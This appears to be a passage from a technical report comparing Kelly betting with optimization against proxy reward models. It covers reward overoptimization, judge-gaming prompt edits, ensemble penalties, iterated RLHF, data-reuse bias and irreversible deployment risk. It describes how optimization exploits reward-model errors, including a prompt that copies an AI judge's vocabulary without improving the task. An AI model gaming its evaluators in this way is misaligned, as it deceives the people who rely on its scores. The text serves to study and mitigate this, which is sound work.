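Developers can also optimize against a score by rewriting a system's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with training a model's weights and with selecting among its outputs. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

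For all three methods, if the proxy's errors span a range of width W, moving K nats from the base policy can increase the average overrating by at most W√(K/2). This bound is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats but the whole range at 2 nats, so it is useful only for weak optimization. Using it also requires developers to measure how much the outputs change. Limiting the length of prompt edits does not limit this change, since one added line can change a model's behaviour completely.

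Wahi's five-output example shows why the same optimization strength can be safe with one proxy and harmful with another. The base policy has an average true reward of 0.31. The first proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Best-of-n raises the average to 0.68 at n = 8, but the average falls to 0.29 by n = 100. With tilting, the average peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried. A restricted form of tilting, which represents changes to a prompt, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate fully on the most overrated output.

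The second proxy overrates the most common output, which is worth nothing. All three methods then make the results worse, and the restricted method ends at 0.04. No positive fraction of full strength would have helped. Wahi concludes that neither the method nor the distance from the base policy is enough to rank the risks, because the result depends on where the proxy's errors are.

### Discounting each output by its own uncertainty

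Developers can lower the scores of outputs whose quality is uncertain and then optimize harder, instead of weakening optimization equally everywhere. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this by training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the average of the five scores with two cautious rules. One uses the lowest score, and the other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance among the five scores.

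When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, best-of-n on the average score still overoptimized at high n, but neither cautious rule did, even at n = 12,500. Final performance was up to about 75% better than with a single reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules combined with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, and that penalty significantly reduced performance. Under ideal tilting, a penalty 20 times larger makes the tilt one twentieth the size, so correcting individual scores let the developers optimize much harder overall.

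Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are forms of the robust approach, in which an imagined adversary lowers uncertain scores. The average score corresponds to an adversary who can change nothing, the lowest score to one with no limits, and, if the uncertainty is normally distributed, the variance penalty to one in between. They also note that a variance estimated from five reward models is typically off by about 71%. A large penalty can push an output's score below the lowest of the five.

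Subtracting a variance penalty differs from the shrinkage that justifies fractional Kelly. If true values average 5 with a variance of 1, and the score's error variance is 4, shrinkage raises a score of 1 to 4.2, whereas a variance penalty lowers it. This difference in direction disappears among the highest scores, which both corrections lower. But developers still have to choose the size of a variance penalty, while the amount of shrinkage follows from the variances.

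Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract it from the score. They trained the network only on GSM8K (school maths problems) and also tested it on harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

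| Test | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak, which choosing a smaller n could not have done. On the two harder tests, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best. Some of the benefit may come from formatting, since in one of the paper's examples the answer the penalty rejected was both wrong and in the wrong format.

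Huang and colleagues also built a cautious method that limits how far the selected outputs can move from the base policy, and its accuracy doesn't fall as n grows. Yu and colleagues object that it treats all unfamiliar outputs alike and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Tuning a single optimization strength, such as n, is therefore a strong alternative to a uniform safeguard. The case for correcting individual scores depends on a good measure of which scores are doubtful.

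### Errors that every reward model shares

Disagreement within an ensemble is a good measure of doubt only if the reward models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when they don't. If each of J models has error variance τ² and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

τ² × [1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ].

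If a single model's errors are as large as the true differences, the best fraction of full strength is 0.5. Averaging five models with independent errors raises it to 0.83, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 0.63. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models can't raise it above 0.67.

Disagreement among the models can also understate their error. When their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the five models' average has 92% of a single model's error variance, but the variance of their scores around that average is only 8% of a single model's error variance. The models share most of their error, so their scores agree closely even when they are wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error, because the scores would be exactly the same if that error were part of the true quality.

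The models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, so they probably shared many errors. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles help more when their members differ before they learn from preferences. Some failures still appeared in every member.

### What a gold reward model cannot show

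A gold reward model is another imperfect proxy. If it shares an error with the proxy being optimized, such as overrating long and confident answers, optimizing for that error raises both scores. The gold reward may keep rising after people would have started to prefer the earlier answers, so the measured peak comes too late. The risk was probably greatest in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, whose gold model and proxies all belonged to the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families, which should reduce the risk somewhat.

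Errors that only the gold model makes can lead a developer to optimize too little. Afrin and Shihab show that if an ensemble is compared with one stronger judge, random noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. The developer could then think the proxies are worse than they are. Using two judges with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate reward model, avoids this.

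Gold models also simplify what people want. Coste and colleagues note that human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Experimenters imitate this by flipping labels at random, which assumes that each comparison has one right answer that people sometimes miss. Real disagreement may instead reflect different values. In that case, more data would not average it away, and an optimization strength that suits most users could be too high for others. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing their formula on human preferences next.

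Checking the peak with people need not be expensive. A developer could show raters pairs of answers to the same prompts, one optimized to the strength where the gold model's score peaked and the other to half that strength. If people prefer the half-strength answers 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. That is less than 1% of the comparisons Gao and colleagues used to train each of their main proxies.

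## Optimizing against the same proxy repeatedly

A bettor with noisy estimates makes a different error on each coin, overestimating some edges and underestimating others, so over a thousand coins the growth rate settles near its average for the chosen fraction of Kelly. A developer who trains a model against the same reward model several times faces the same errors each time. If the reward model scores an answer 10 points too high in the first round, it still does in the fourth.

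*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) makes a similar point about scientific publishing. A journal or conference decides on each paper only once, so errors that cancel out across all submissions don't cancel out for any one paper.

### How tilts add up

Each tilt by β multiplies every output's probability by exp(β × score), then rescales. Applying k tilts in a row, each to the result of the last, gives exactly the same policy as a single tilt of kβ. For small tilts, KL divergence from the original policy grows with the square of the total tilt, so k rounds produce k² times the divergence of one round.

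In the earlier example with four answers, where errors were as large as true differences, the best tilt was half of full strength, or β = 0.01. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps applying that tilt. Each nat of divergence still carries a penalty of 50 points.

| Rounds | Total β | Gain in true value | Cost if each round counts only its own step | Cost of divergence from the base policy | Net gain |
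|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 2.91 | 1.45 | 4.31 | −1.39 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 3.80 | 1.89 | 7.40 | −3.60 |

Four rounds at half strength add up to twice full strength, which is four times the best tilt. Together they lose about seven times as much as the first round gained.

The developer may not notice this. If the training penalty measures divergence from the policy that each round started with, the four rounds appear to incur a total penalty of only 1.89 points, and each round looks worthwhile. Measuring divergence this way would be right if the penalty's only purpose were to keep each training step stable. But if the penalty is meant to preserve the base policy's other abilities, or to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model scores reliably, the relevant quantity is the total distance from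 the base policy.

Repeating the optimization can also lower true value directly. In the example where the base policy gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000, one round at half strength raises the share of harmful answers to 0.95%. A second round raises it to 37%, and a third to 97%.

Repeated rounds of best-of-n also compound. *BOND* (2024) describes a training method that teaches a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, then repeats the process from the improved model. Applying best-of-n M times in a row is equivalent to applying best-of-nᴹ once to the original policy. The method uses this deliberately, because a small n limits the compute for each step and nobody has to choose a large n in advance. But the effective n can become very large without anyone choosing it. Four rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to best-of-10,000, which in the same example raises the share of harmful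 answers from 0.1% after one round to 63%.

### Starting again and collecting new data

The simplest way to stop tilts from adding up is to start each round from the base policy. With the same reward model and the same β, each round then reproduces the previous result. Measuring the penalty from the original base policy also stops tilts from adding up in the ideal case, because further training brings the model closer to the tilted policy with β = 1/λ but not beyond it.

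Neither of these makes the reward model more accurate, which takes new data. Suppose that each round uses a new reward model whose errors are independent of the earlier ones. Tilting by β towards each of k reward models in turn is the same as tilting by kβ towards their average score. The average has an error variance of τ²/k, so the best total tilt is

β = (1/λ) × s²/(s² + τ²/k).

When a single model's errors are as large as the true differences, this is k/(k + 1) of full strength, or four fifths for four models. With the variances and penalty from the four-answer example, using four models instead of one raises the best net gain from 0.5 to 0.8 points, according to the small-tilt formula.

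Even with new data, the developer still has to take smaller steps. To reach the best total, each of the four rounds should use a fifth of full strength. Four rounds at half strength again add up to twice full strength, which is two and a half times the new best total. They lose about 1 point, compared with 4 points under the same formula if all four rounds use one reward model.

New comparisons can help more than this if they come from the optimized model's own outputs, because optimization makes the reward model's mistakes more common and so easier to find. In the harmful-answer example, 1,000 outputs from the base policy would probably include no harmful answers, but after one round at half strength, 1,000 outputs would include nine or ten on average.

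### Experiments with repeated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether new data restore the gains. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model against a reward model based on human preferences. In the iterated version, they collect preferences on the latest model's outputs, train a new reward model and optimize again.

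Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on the labels. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the base policy, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence by the fourth round. The best version trained each reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds so far. Having more data explains part of its advantage, but not all of the improvement over the first round, because versions that kept the training set at its original size also avoided the collapse. It therefore also matters that the comparisons come from recent outputs.

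The results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's model. That version overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A version that handled its preference data the same way but restarted each round from the base policy improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety in the model's outputs, which left later rounds with little to optimize.

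A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final model. Results improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely didn't recover. The method worked better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters.

A new reward model therefore restored the gains when training also restarted, but was not enough to repair a model that had already overoptimized. Even the best version showed some overoptimization after four rounds, and most methods stopped improving much after three. The experiment can't measure how much harm reusing one reward model does, because every version collected new preferences in each round. It also used small models and a very weak KL penalty, so larger models with stronger penalties might recover more easily.

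### Adding to a bet on one event

A Kelly bettor who gets a second chance to bet on the same coin toss at the same odds bets nothing more, because the bettor takes into account the first stake, which was already the best size. A developer who measures divergence only from the latest policy is like a bettor who forgets the first stake and places it again.

However, remembering the first stake doesn't always keep the total small. The computer scientist Todd Proebsting emailed Thorp a case where it doesn't, now called Proebsting's paradox. *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty* (Zambrano, 2014) works through the paradox and extends it.

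An event has a 50% chance of happening, and a bookmaker pays 2 to 1. The Kelly stake is 25% of wealth. Before the event is settled, the bookmaker improves the odds on new bets to 5 to 1. The bettor now has 75% of the original wealth left after a loss and 150% after a win, and chooses an extra stake f to maximize

½ ln(0.75 − f) + ½ ln(1.5 + 5f).

The bettor now stakes another 22.5%, which brings the total to 47.5%. Someone who had waited for odds of 5 to 1 would have staked only 40%, so the bettor who started early risks more money at worse average odds.

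The second stake makes sense given the first. Once odds of 5 to 1 are available, the first bet is a poor one to hold, and selling it would cost 12.5% of the original wealth. The bettor effectively has the other 87.5% and stakes 40% of that, which keeps 52.5% of the original wealth safe. The mistake was to size the first bet as if no better offer would come. If there had been a 50% chance of the better odds, the best first stake would have been zero.

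Thorp extended the sequence to odds of 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each offer, the Kelly bettor stakes a quarter of the remaining cash. After ten offers, the bettor has staked 94% of the original wealth on one event, although a single Kelly bet on an event with a 50% chance is never more than half of the bettor's wealth.

Zambrano shows that fractional Kelly has the same flaw. A half Kelly bettor who stakes 12.5% at 2 to 1 and is then offered 5 to 1 stakes another 12.5%, according to the belief-mixing identity. The total is 25%, whereas a half Kelly bettor who bets only at 5 to 1 stakes 20%. A bookmaker who knows how a full or half Kelly bettor chooses stakes can offer a series of improving odds that gets them to stake almost all their wealth for almost no expected growth. For example, a full Kelly bettor might end up with 90% of their wealth on a fair coin toss that leaves them with either a tenth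 of their original wealth or ten times that original wealth.

Fractional Kelly fails because the bettor never becomes suspicious enough. A half Kelly bettor who starts with a probability of 50% never lowers it below 25%, however long the odds. Zambrano instead proposes a "doubly conservative" bettor, whose probability falls towards zero quickly enough as the odds lengthen. One version takes a geometric average of the bettor's own probability and the probability implied by the odds, where fractional Kelly takes an arithmetic average. With equal weights, a bettor who starts at 50% never puts more than about 19% of their wealth on the event, whatever schedule the bookmaker offers.

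When the good odds are real, the cap gives up a lot of growth in wealth. At 1,000 to 1 on a fair coin toss, this bettor would stake about 2% of their wealth, compared with almost 50% under full Kelly. Zambrano offers this way of revising beliefs only as an example of what would block the paradox, and doesn't defend it.

The paradox differs from repeated tilting because the bettor faces new odds and responds to them correctly. But in both cases a sequence of reasonable steps can add up to an excessive bet on one uncertain thing, and reducing every step by a constant fraction doesn't limit the total. A developer can limit the total directly by measuring divergence from the original base policy, but a bettor would have to plan for offers that may never come.

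### Searching the same data many times

Developers also reuse the same evidence when they try many settings, prompts or reward models and keep whichever scores best. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a general limit on the resulting bias. If each result has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the chosen result overstates its true value by at most

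σ√(2I)

on average. Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the noisy results and the choice. Someone who decides what to report before seeing any data uses no information, so their result has no selection bias. Picking the highest of 1,000 results that differ only by noise uses ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The limit is then 3.7σ, and the actual bias is about 3.2σ.

The formula resembles σ√(2K), the limit on how much K nats of divergence can raise the average reward. Both describe how far an average can move when its distribution changes by a given amount. Optimization uses that movement to find better outputs, but when the scores are only noise, the outputs it finds are overrated and no better.

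In an adaptive search, each result influences what the researcher tries next, so there is no fixed list of options to count. Russo and Zou prove that the information gained from successive results adds up. A researcher can therefore set a limit on total information in advance and stop on reaching it. If every step adds the same amount of information, the bound on bias grows with the square root of the number of steps.

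Adding noise to each result before anyone sees it slows the growth of error from reusing the same proxy. The noise makes early answers less accurate but keeps later ones usable. In one model, the error after k questions can grow like √k without added noise, but no faster than the fourth root of k with suitable noise. Over 10,000 questions, these growth factors are 100 and 10.

A held-out set, meaning data kept aside to check a finished model, loses its value in the same way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrates this using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

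An imaginary analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both the training set and the held-out set, and had the same sign in each. The analyst then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. Each attribute happened to predict the held-out labels slightly better than guessing, and combining 500 of them added these small advantages together.

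Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure, Thresholdout, that limits what the analyst learns from the held-out set. If a result on that set is close to the training result, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise the analyst sees the held-out result with some noise added. In the same experiment, this prevented the false improvement. With Thresholdout, the analyst can use the held-out set to check a huge number of results, as long as they don't overfit the training data too many times.

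A developer who uses the same 1,000 trusted ratings to choose the optimization strength in every round faces a similar problem to this analyst. The ratings give an unbiased estimate for a strength chosen in advance, but they become less reliable as more decisions depend on them. The developer can avoid this by collecting fresh ratings in each round or by keeping a separate set for one final check.

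Li uses these ideas to derive a search budget for trading strategies. The best of N worthless strategies, tested on n effectively independent periods, has an apparent Sharpe ratio of up to about √(2 ln N/n) per period. If no real strategy can exceed a ratio of ρ, a real one is likely to stand out only if

2 ln N < ρ²n,

up to a constant. For an adaptive search, the mutual information from Russo and Zou's limit replaces ln N. Free parameters draw on the same budget, at roughly one nat each.

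In Li's example, twenty years of daily data on one asset provide a budget of about 23 nats, assuming a maximum annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. Trying 500 variants of a simple trading rule uses about 12 nats. Even if all 500 are worthless, the best could appear to have an annual Sharpe ratio of nearly 1.2. If the task is to predict monthly instead of daily returns, the budget falls to 2.3 nats, enough to compare about three strategies.

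Li also proposes measuring the bias from a search by repeating the whole search without the most recent data, then testing both winners on those data. The gap between their results is an upper limit on the bias, provided that the extra data didn't lead the full search to a worse strategy. But each repetition uses up some of the held-out period. Ten would use about 4.6 of the roughly 8 nats that seven years of daily data supply at the same settings. Li ran the test once, for a search over 72 strategies with a held-out period of seven years. The limit was 0.80 on the annual Sharpe ratio, about as large as the edges the search was meant to find.

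## Ruin and irreversible loss

A developer who tilts a model too far, or searches the same data too often, can usually make up the loss later, but some losses are permanent. The Kelly rule ensures that a bettor on a simple coin never loses everything. This protection depends on how the bets work, and AI systems that act in the world don't always meet the same conditions.

### Ruin, drawdown and low returns

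Ruin is a loss from which no later success can recover. If wealth multiplies from bet to bet, ruin means a wealth of exactly zero, because a bettor with even one cent left could in theory win back a fortune. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) uses this definition. A drawdown is a fall below an earlier level of wealth, and later wins can reverse it however deep it is.

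Someone who always bets the same share of their wealth on a coin, below 100%, never reaches zero, so Thorp uses a looser definition of ruin. A bettor is ruined if, as the number of bets grows, their wealth becomes almost certain to be below any given amount, however small. On the 60% coin, this happens to anyone who keeps betting more than about 39% of their wealth.

Ruin is a separate problem from a low expected return. A bettor who stakes everything on every toss has the highest expected wealth but almost certainly goes broke, while one who never bets has no expected profit and no risk of ruin.

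An AI system can have a high average reward and still risk ruin, too. Marklund and colleagues call a system's performance catastrophic if its expected reward is below a safety threshold. The threshold can be no higher than the best expected reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's goals. Rewards in their model run from −1 to 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a system earns 1 with 99% probability and −1 otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.98, so its performance isn't catastrophic under this definition, despite a 1% chance of the worst possible outcome. Whether that chance is acceptable depends partly on whether anyone could recover from the outcome, which the average doesn't show.

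### The chance of losing half

Thorp gives a formula for the chance that a bettor's wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting level. The formula applies to a continuous model, in which the bettor makes many tiny bets, knows the edge and can adjust the stake at any time.

If μ is the edge and σ² the variance of the profit per unit staked, a bettor who stakes c times the Kelly amount has a growth rate of (c − c²/2)μ²/σ². The variance of the logarithm of wealth is c²μ²/σ² per bet. Twice the first divided by the second is

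a = 2/c − 1.

Suppose the bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For this value of a, the expected value of wealth⁻ᵃ stays constant at 1, because the effects of growth and volatility cancel out. If wealth ever falls to x, the quantity equals x⁻ᵃ at that moment. If it never does, wealth eventually grows without limit and the quantity shrinks to zero. The chance P of ever falling to x must therefore satisfy P × x⁻ᵃ = 1, which gives

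P = x^(2/c − 1).

Thorp's earlier versions of the formula had the exponent wrong by a factor of two. A similar calculation gives the chance of doubling the starting wealth before halving it. The table shows both chances for a known edge. The last column shows what happens if the bettor's estimate is twice the true edge.

| Fraction of Kelly (c) | Share of maximum growth | Chance of doubling before halving | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever halving if the true edge is half the estimate |
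|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 44% | 99% | 1/128 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 89% | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 56% | 0.79 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Moving from full to half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth but cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth by three quarters. A bettor whose wealth has grown tenfold faces the same chance of losing half of the new amount. Over an unlimited number of bets, even a quarter Kelly bettor is certain to lose half of some earlier peak.

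Overestimating the edge removes most of the protection that fractional Kelly provides. If the estimate is twice the true edge, a bettor who intends to stake half Kelly actually stakes full Kelly, and has an even chance of losing half their bankroll at some point. A bettor who intends to stake full Kelly actually stakes twice that, which reduces their growth rate to zero and makes a halving certain eventually. Thorp notes that in practice, bettors who suffer a large fall generally quit or can no longer afford the minimum bet. Their loss is then permanent, even if they could in theory have recovered from it.

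Correcting the stake for estimation error maximizes growth, but it gives no more security than full Kelly. In the example with noisy estimates of 55% and 45% coins, halving the stake to 10% gave the highest possible growth on the coins the bettor backed. That stake is full Kelly for those coins, so the bettor still has about an even chance of losing half their bankroll at some point. To also get the security of half Kelly, they would have to halve the stake again, to 5%.

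### Trading growth for security

MacLean, Ziemba and Blazenko treat the choice of stake as a trade-off between growth and security in *Growth Versus Security in Dynamic Investment Analysis* (1992). An investor could, for example, minimize the probability of ruin while still making a positive return, rather than only maximize growth. Hakobyan and Lototsky explain that some of the resulting strategies change over time and others are ordinary fractional Kelly.

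The 1992 paper gives the example of a skilled blackjack card counter, whose average edge is about 2%. *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, by Ziemba and MacLean, reproduces its graph, which treats the game as a coin flip with a 51% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is 2% of wealth. Betting 1% instead lowers growth by 25% and raises the chance of doubling one's wealth before losing half of it from 67% to 89%, according to Ziemba's *The Capital Growth Theory of Investment*. Raising the stake above 2% reduces both growth and security, so someone who cares only about those two things should never bet more than 2%.

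Hakobyan and Lototsky measure risk by the variance of growth instead. With a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, full Kelly is a 50% stake. An investor who maximizes the growth rate minus the variance stakes only about 20%. This cuts growth per bet by 38%, from 0.13 to 0.08, but cuts the variance from about 0.22 to 0.03.

Busseti and colleagues set a limit on the risk of drawdown directly. For instance, an investor might accept at most a 10% chance that wealth ever falls below 70% of its starting level. Their method maximizes growth subject to the condition

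expected value of (wealth after one bet ÷ wealth before it)^(−λ) ≤ 1,

where λ is ln 0.1/ln 0.7, or 6.46. They prove that any bet meeting this condition keeps the risk below 10%, using much the same argument as the one for Thorp's formula. The condition also limits the chance of losing half to about 1.1%. In the continuous model with one kind of bet, the largest stake that meets it is 27% of Kelly, which gives 46% of the maximum growth.

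When several bets are available at once, fractional Kelly can be a poor way to reduce risk. Busseti and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of betting, each with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes. About 3% of the payoffs were extreme, and these were spread randomly across the bets and outcomes.

| Strategy | Growth rate | Chance of falling below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 0.062 | 39.7% |
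| Risk-constrained Kelly | 0.047 | 9.9% |
| Fractional Kelly | about 0.035 | 10% |

In one simulation, the constrained strategy grew about a third faster than fractional Kelly for the same risk. Full Kelly put a large share of wealth on one bet, and fractional Kelly shrinks every bet by the same factor, while the constrained strategy also spread money across other bets. But in a second simulation with a different distribution of returns, fractional Kelly did essentially as well. For a single bet with two outcomes, the constrained stake is always either full Kelly or a fraction of it. All these comparisons assume that the investor knows the probabilities, so overestimating the edge would weaken the constraint's protection too.

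### Security over a limited number of bets

Many bettors care about their wealth on a particular date, not about all future drawdowns. *Growth-Security Investment Strategy for Long and Short Runs* (1993) presents a strategy that maximizes growth while keeping a chosen probability of at least matching a risk-free return over any finite period.

*Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (Long, 2026) solves a related problem exactly. Suppose a bettor will bet on a fixed number of tosses of the 60% coin and wants to maximize the amount they have at least a 90% chance of reaching by the end. They should find the largest number of heads they have at least a 90% chance of getting, divide it by the number of tosses, and bet full Kelly as if that share were the coin's probability of heads. If the share is half or less, they shouldn't bet.

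In 100 tosses, the bettor has at least a 90% chance of getting 54 or more heads, so the best stake is 0.54 − 0.46 = 8%, or 0.4 of the full Kelly stake. A bettor who starts with $100 and uses this stake has at least a 90% chance of finishing with $138 or more, compared with $66 or more for a full Kelly bettor. The best stake is zero for ten tosses and 16% for 1,000. Long proves that it approaches the full Kelly stake as the number of bets grows.

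A short horizon doesn't always call for a smaller stake, though. Long's own example maximizes median wealth after three tosses. The median result is two heads, so the best stake is one third of wealth, well above the Kelly stake of one fifth. Median final wealth is then about 119 dollars, compared with 115 at the Kelly stake. So a limited horizon justifies caution only if the bettor is trying to protect against bad results.

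### Why a Kelly bettor is never ruined

A Kelly bettor who bets on an ordinary coin always holds back some cash. Busseti and colleagues point out that this is enough to prevent ruin, because wealth after a bet can't fall below the cash held back. The argument assumes that bettors can make their stakes as small as they like and can't lose more than they stake.

Real bets have a minimum size, but this usually matters little. A full Kelly bettor with 100 dollars and a one-dollar minimum can no longer place the right stake on the 60% coin once their wealth falls below 5 dollars. The chance of ever falling that far is at most 5%. A half Kelly bettor reaches the minimum sooner, at 10 dollars, but has only about a 0.1% chance of ever falling that far. Thorp notes that the probability of ruin is negligible if the minimum bet is small compared with starting wealth.

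Losses are more serious when they can exceed the stake, as they can for investors who borrow money or sell shares they don't own. In Thorp's example of an investment in Berkshire Hathaway, the Kelly formula calls for holding shares worth 6.2 times the investor's wealth, mostly with borrowed money. In October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6% in a single day. A fall of that size in Berkshire's price would have cost the investor about 140% of their wealth. The formula accounts for volatility but assumes that prices never jump.

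A fractional Kelly investor can be ruined in the same way. Ziemba and MacLean simulated 3,000 runs of 40 years, in which investors started with $1,000 and divided their wealth between shares and treasury bills once a year. Full Kelly meant borrowing to hold 153% of wealth in shares. At about half of Kelly, investors didn't need to borrow, and the worst run ended with $701. At 78% of Kelly, they borrowed, and the worst run ended almost $5,000 in debt.

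The Kelly formula can allow for larger losses if the bettor knows how large they could be. Thorp gives a version for a bet that wins b or loses a for each unit staked, with probabilities p and q:

f = (bp − aq)/(ab).

Suppose a bet wins one unit 99.9% of the time and otherwise loses 100 units. Kelly sets one unit at about 0.9% of wealth, so a loss leaves the bettor with about a tenth of their money. But if the loss is actually 1,000 units, the bettor loses about nine times their wealth. Underestimating the largest possible loss can therefore cause ruin in one bet, whereas overestimating the edge on an ordinary coin slows growth or makes wealth shrink gradually.

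Avoiding ruin is also a weak form of safety. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investment with an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth. A bettor who staked that much and lost would technically avoid ruin but would need to multiply their remaining money by about 40 to recover. The investor who found the opportunity, Mohnish Pabrai, put in 10%.

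### Whether AI training and deployment meet the same conditions

The comparison from here on is this report's own. Training in an isolated environment resembles ordinary betting. Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and go back to one if further training makes the model worse. A checkpoint is like the cash a bettor hasn't staked, because a failed run can't damage it. The developer loses the computing time and work that went into the run. Optimization strength is also divisible, since the developer can make β as small as they like.

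In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the base policy worked much better than continuing from an overoptimized model. So developers can recover from a mistake that would be permanent for the current version of a model, but only if they notice the problem and have saved a good checkpoint.

Restoring a checkpoint repairs the model but doesn't undo actions the system has already taken in the world. A company can recover a deleted file if it kept a backup, but it can't make a secret private again after the system has published it. Releasing the model's weights publicly is also hard to reverse, because other people can keep copies after the developer withdraws the original.

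The loss can also exceed anything the developer staked. In Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid, the utility company already has a working grid managed by people. The company might hope to save a few hours of programming, but it puts the grid and everyone who depends on it at risk. The people who would bear most of the loss may not share in the savings or have any say in the decision.

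Some actions are also all-or-nothing, such as sending a payment. Training an agent at half strength may make it less likely to send a harmful payment, but doesn't make the payment any smaller if the agent sends it.

### Surviving a thousand deployments

If a single failure would be ruinous, what matters is the chance that none occurs. With n independent deployments and a risk r in each, that chance is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 deployments, the risk in each must be at most

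r = 1 − 0.9^(1/1,000) = 0.000105,

or about 1 in 9,500. A risk of 1 in 1,000 may sound small, but it would leave only a 37% chance of getting through all of them. With a million deployments, each risk would have to be below about 1 in 9.5 million.

Any constant risk makes a catastrophe almost certain if deployments continue forever. Long-term survival is possible only if the risk keeps falling. If it were 5% in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 90%.

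Testing can't easily show that a risk is this low. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 9,500, a developer would need about 28,000 independent tests without a failure. That is 28 times the number of deployments the developer wanted to protect, and the tests would have to represent real use. Most of the confidence would have to come from evidence about how the system works or the safeguards around it.

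Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, but a shared flaw makes them all fail together or not at all. The chance of no failures is then 99.9%, compared with 37% if failures were independent. Correlation therefore helps if one failure would be as bad as a thousand.

Correlation is harmful if people can cope with a few failures but not with many at once. Suppose that society could recover from up to nine failures among 1,000 deployments, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of failing. The chance of ten or more failures is about 1 in 9 million if the risks are independent, but 1 in 1,000 if a shared flaw makes all the deployments fail together. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so neither the average nor the risk of a single deployment shows the difference.

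### What a smaller stake could mean

A bettor who halves the stake loses half as much on a losing bet but is just as likely to lose. By contrast, if a single copy of a model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a developer who deploys half as many copies roughly halves the chance of catastrophe but doesn't make it any less severe.

Under these conditions, the trade-off between growth and security becomes a limit on total exposure. If each deployment has an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, a developer who insists on a 90% chance of avoiding one can make at most 105 deployments. The 10% risk has to cover the whole programme. If the developer allowed a 10% risk at each of ten stages, the chance of getting through all of them would be only 35%.

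Staged release, in which a developer starts with a few users and expands gradually, also provides information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that gives each deployment an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, and that there are no serious failures without the flaw. Releasing 1,000 copies at once would cause an average of ten failures if the flaw exists, or one when averaged over both possibilities.

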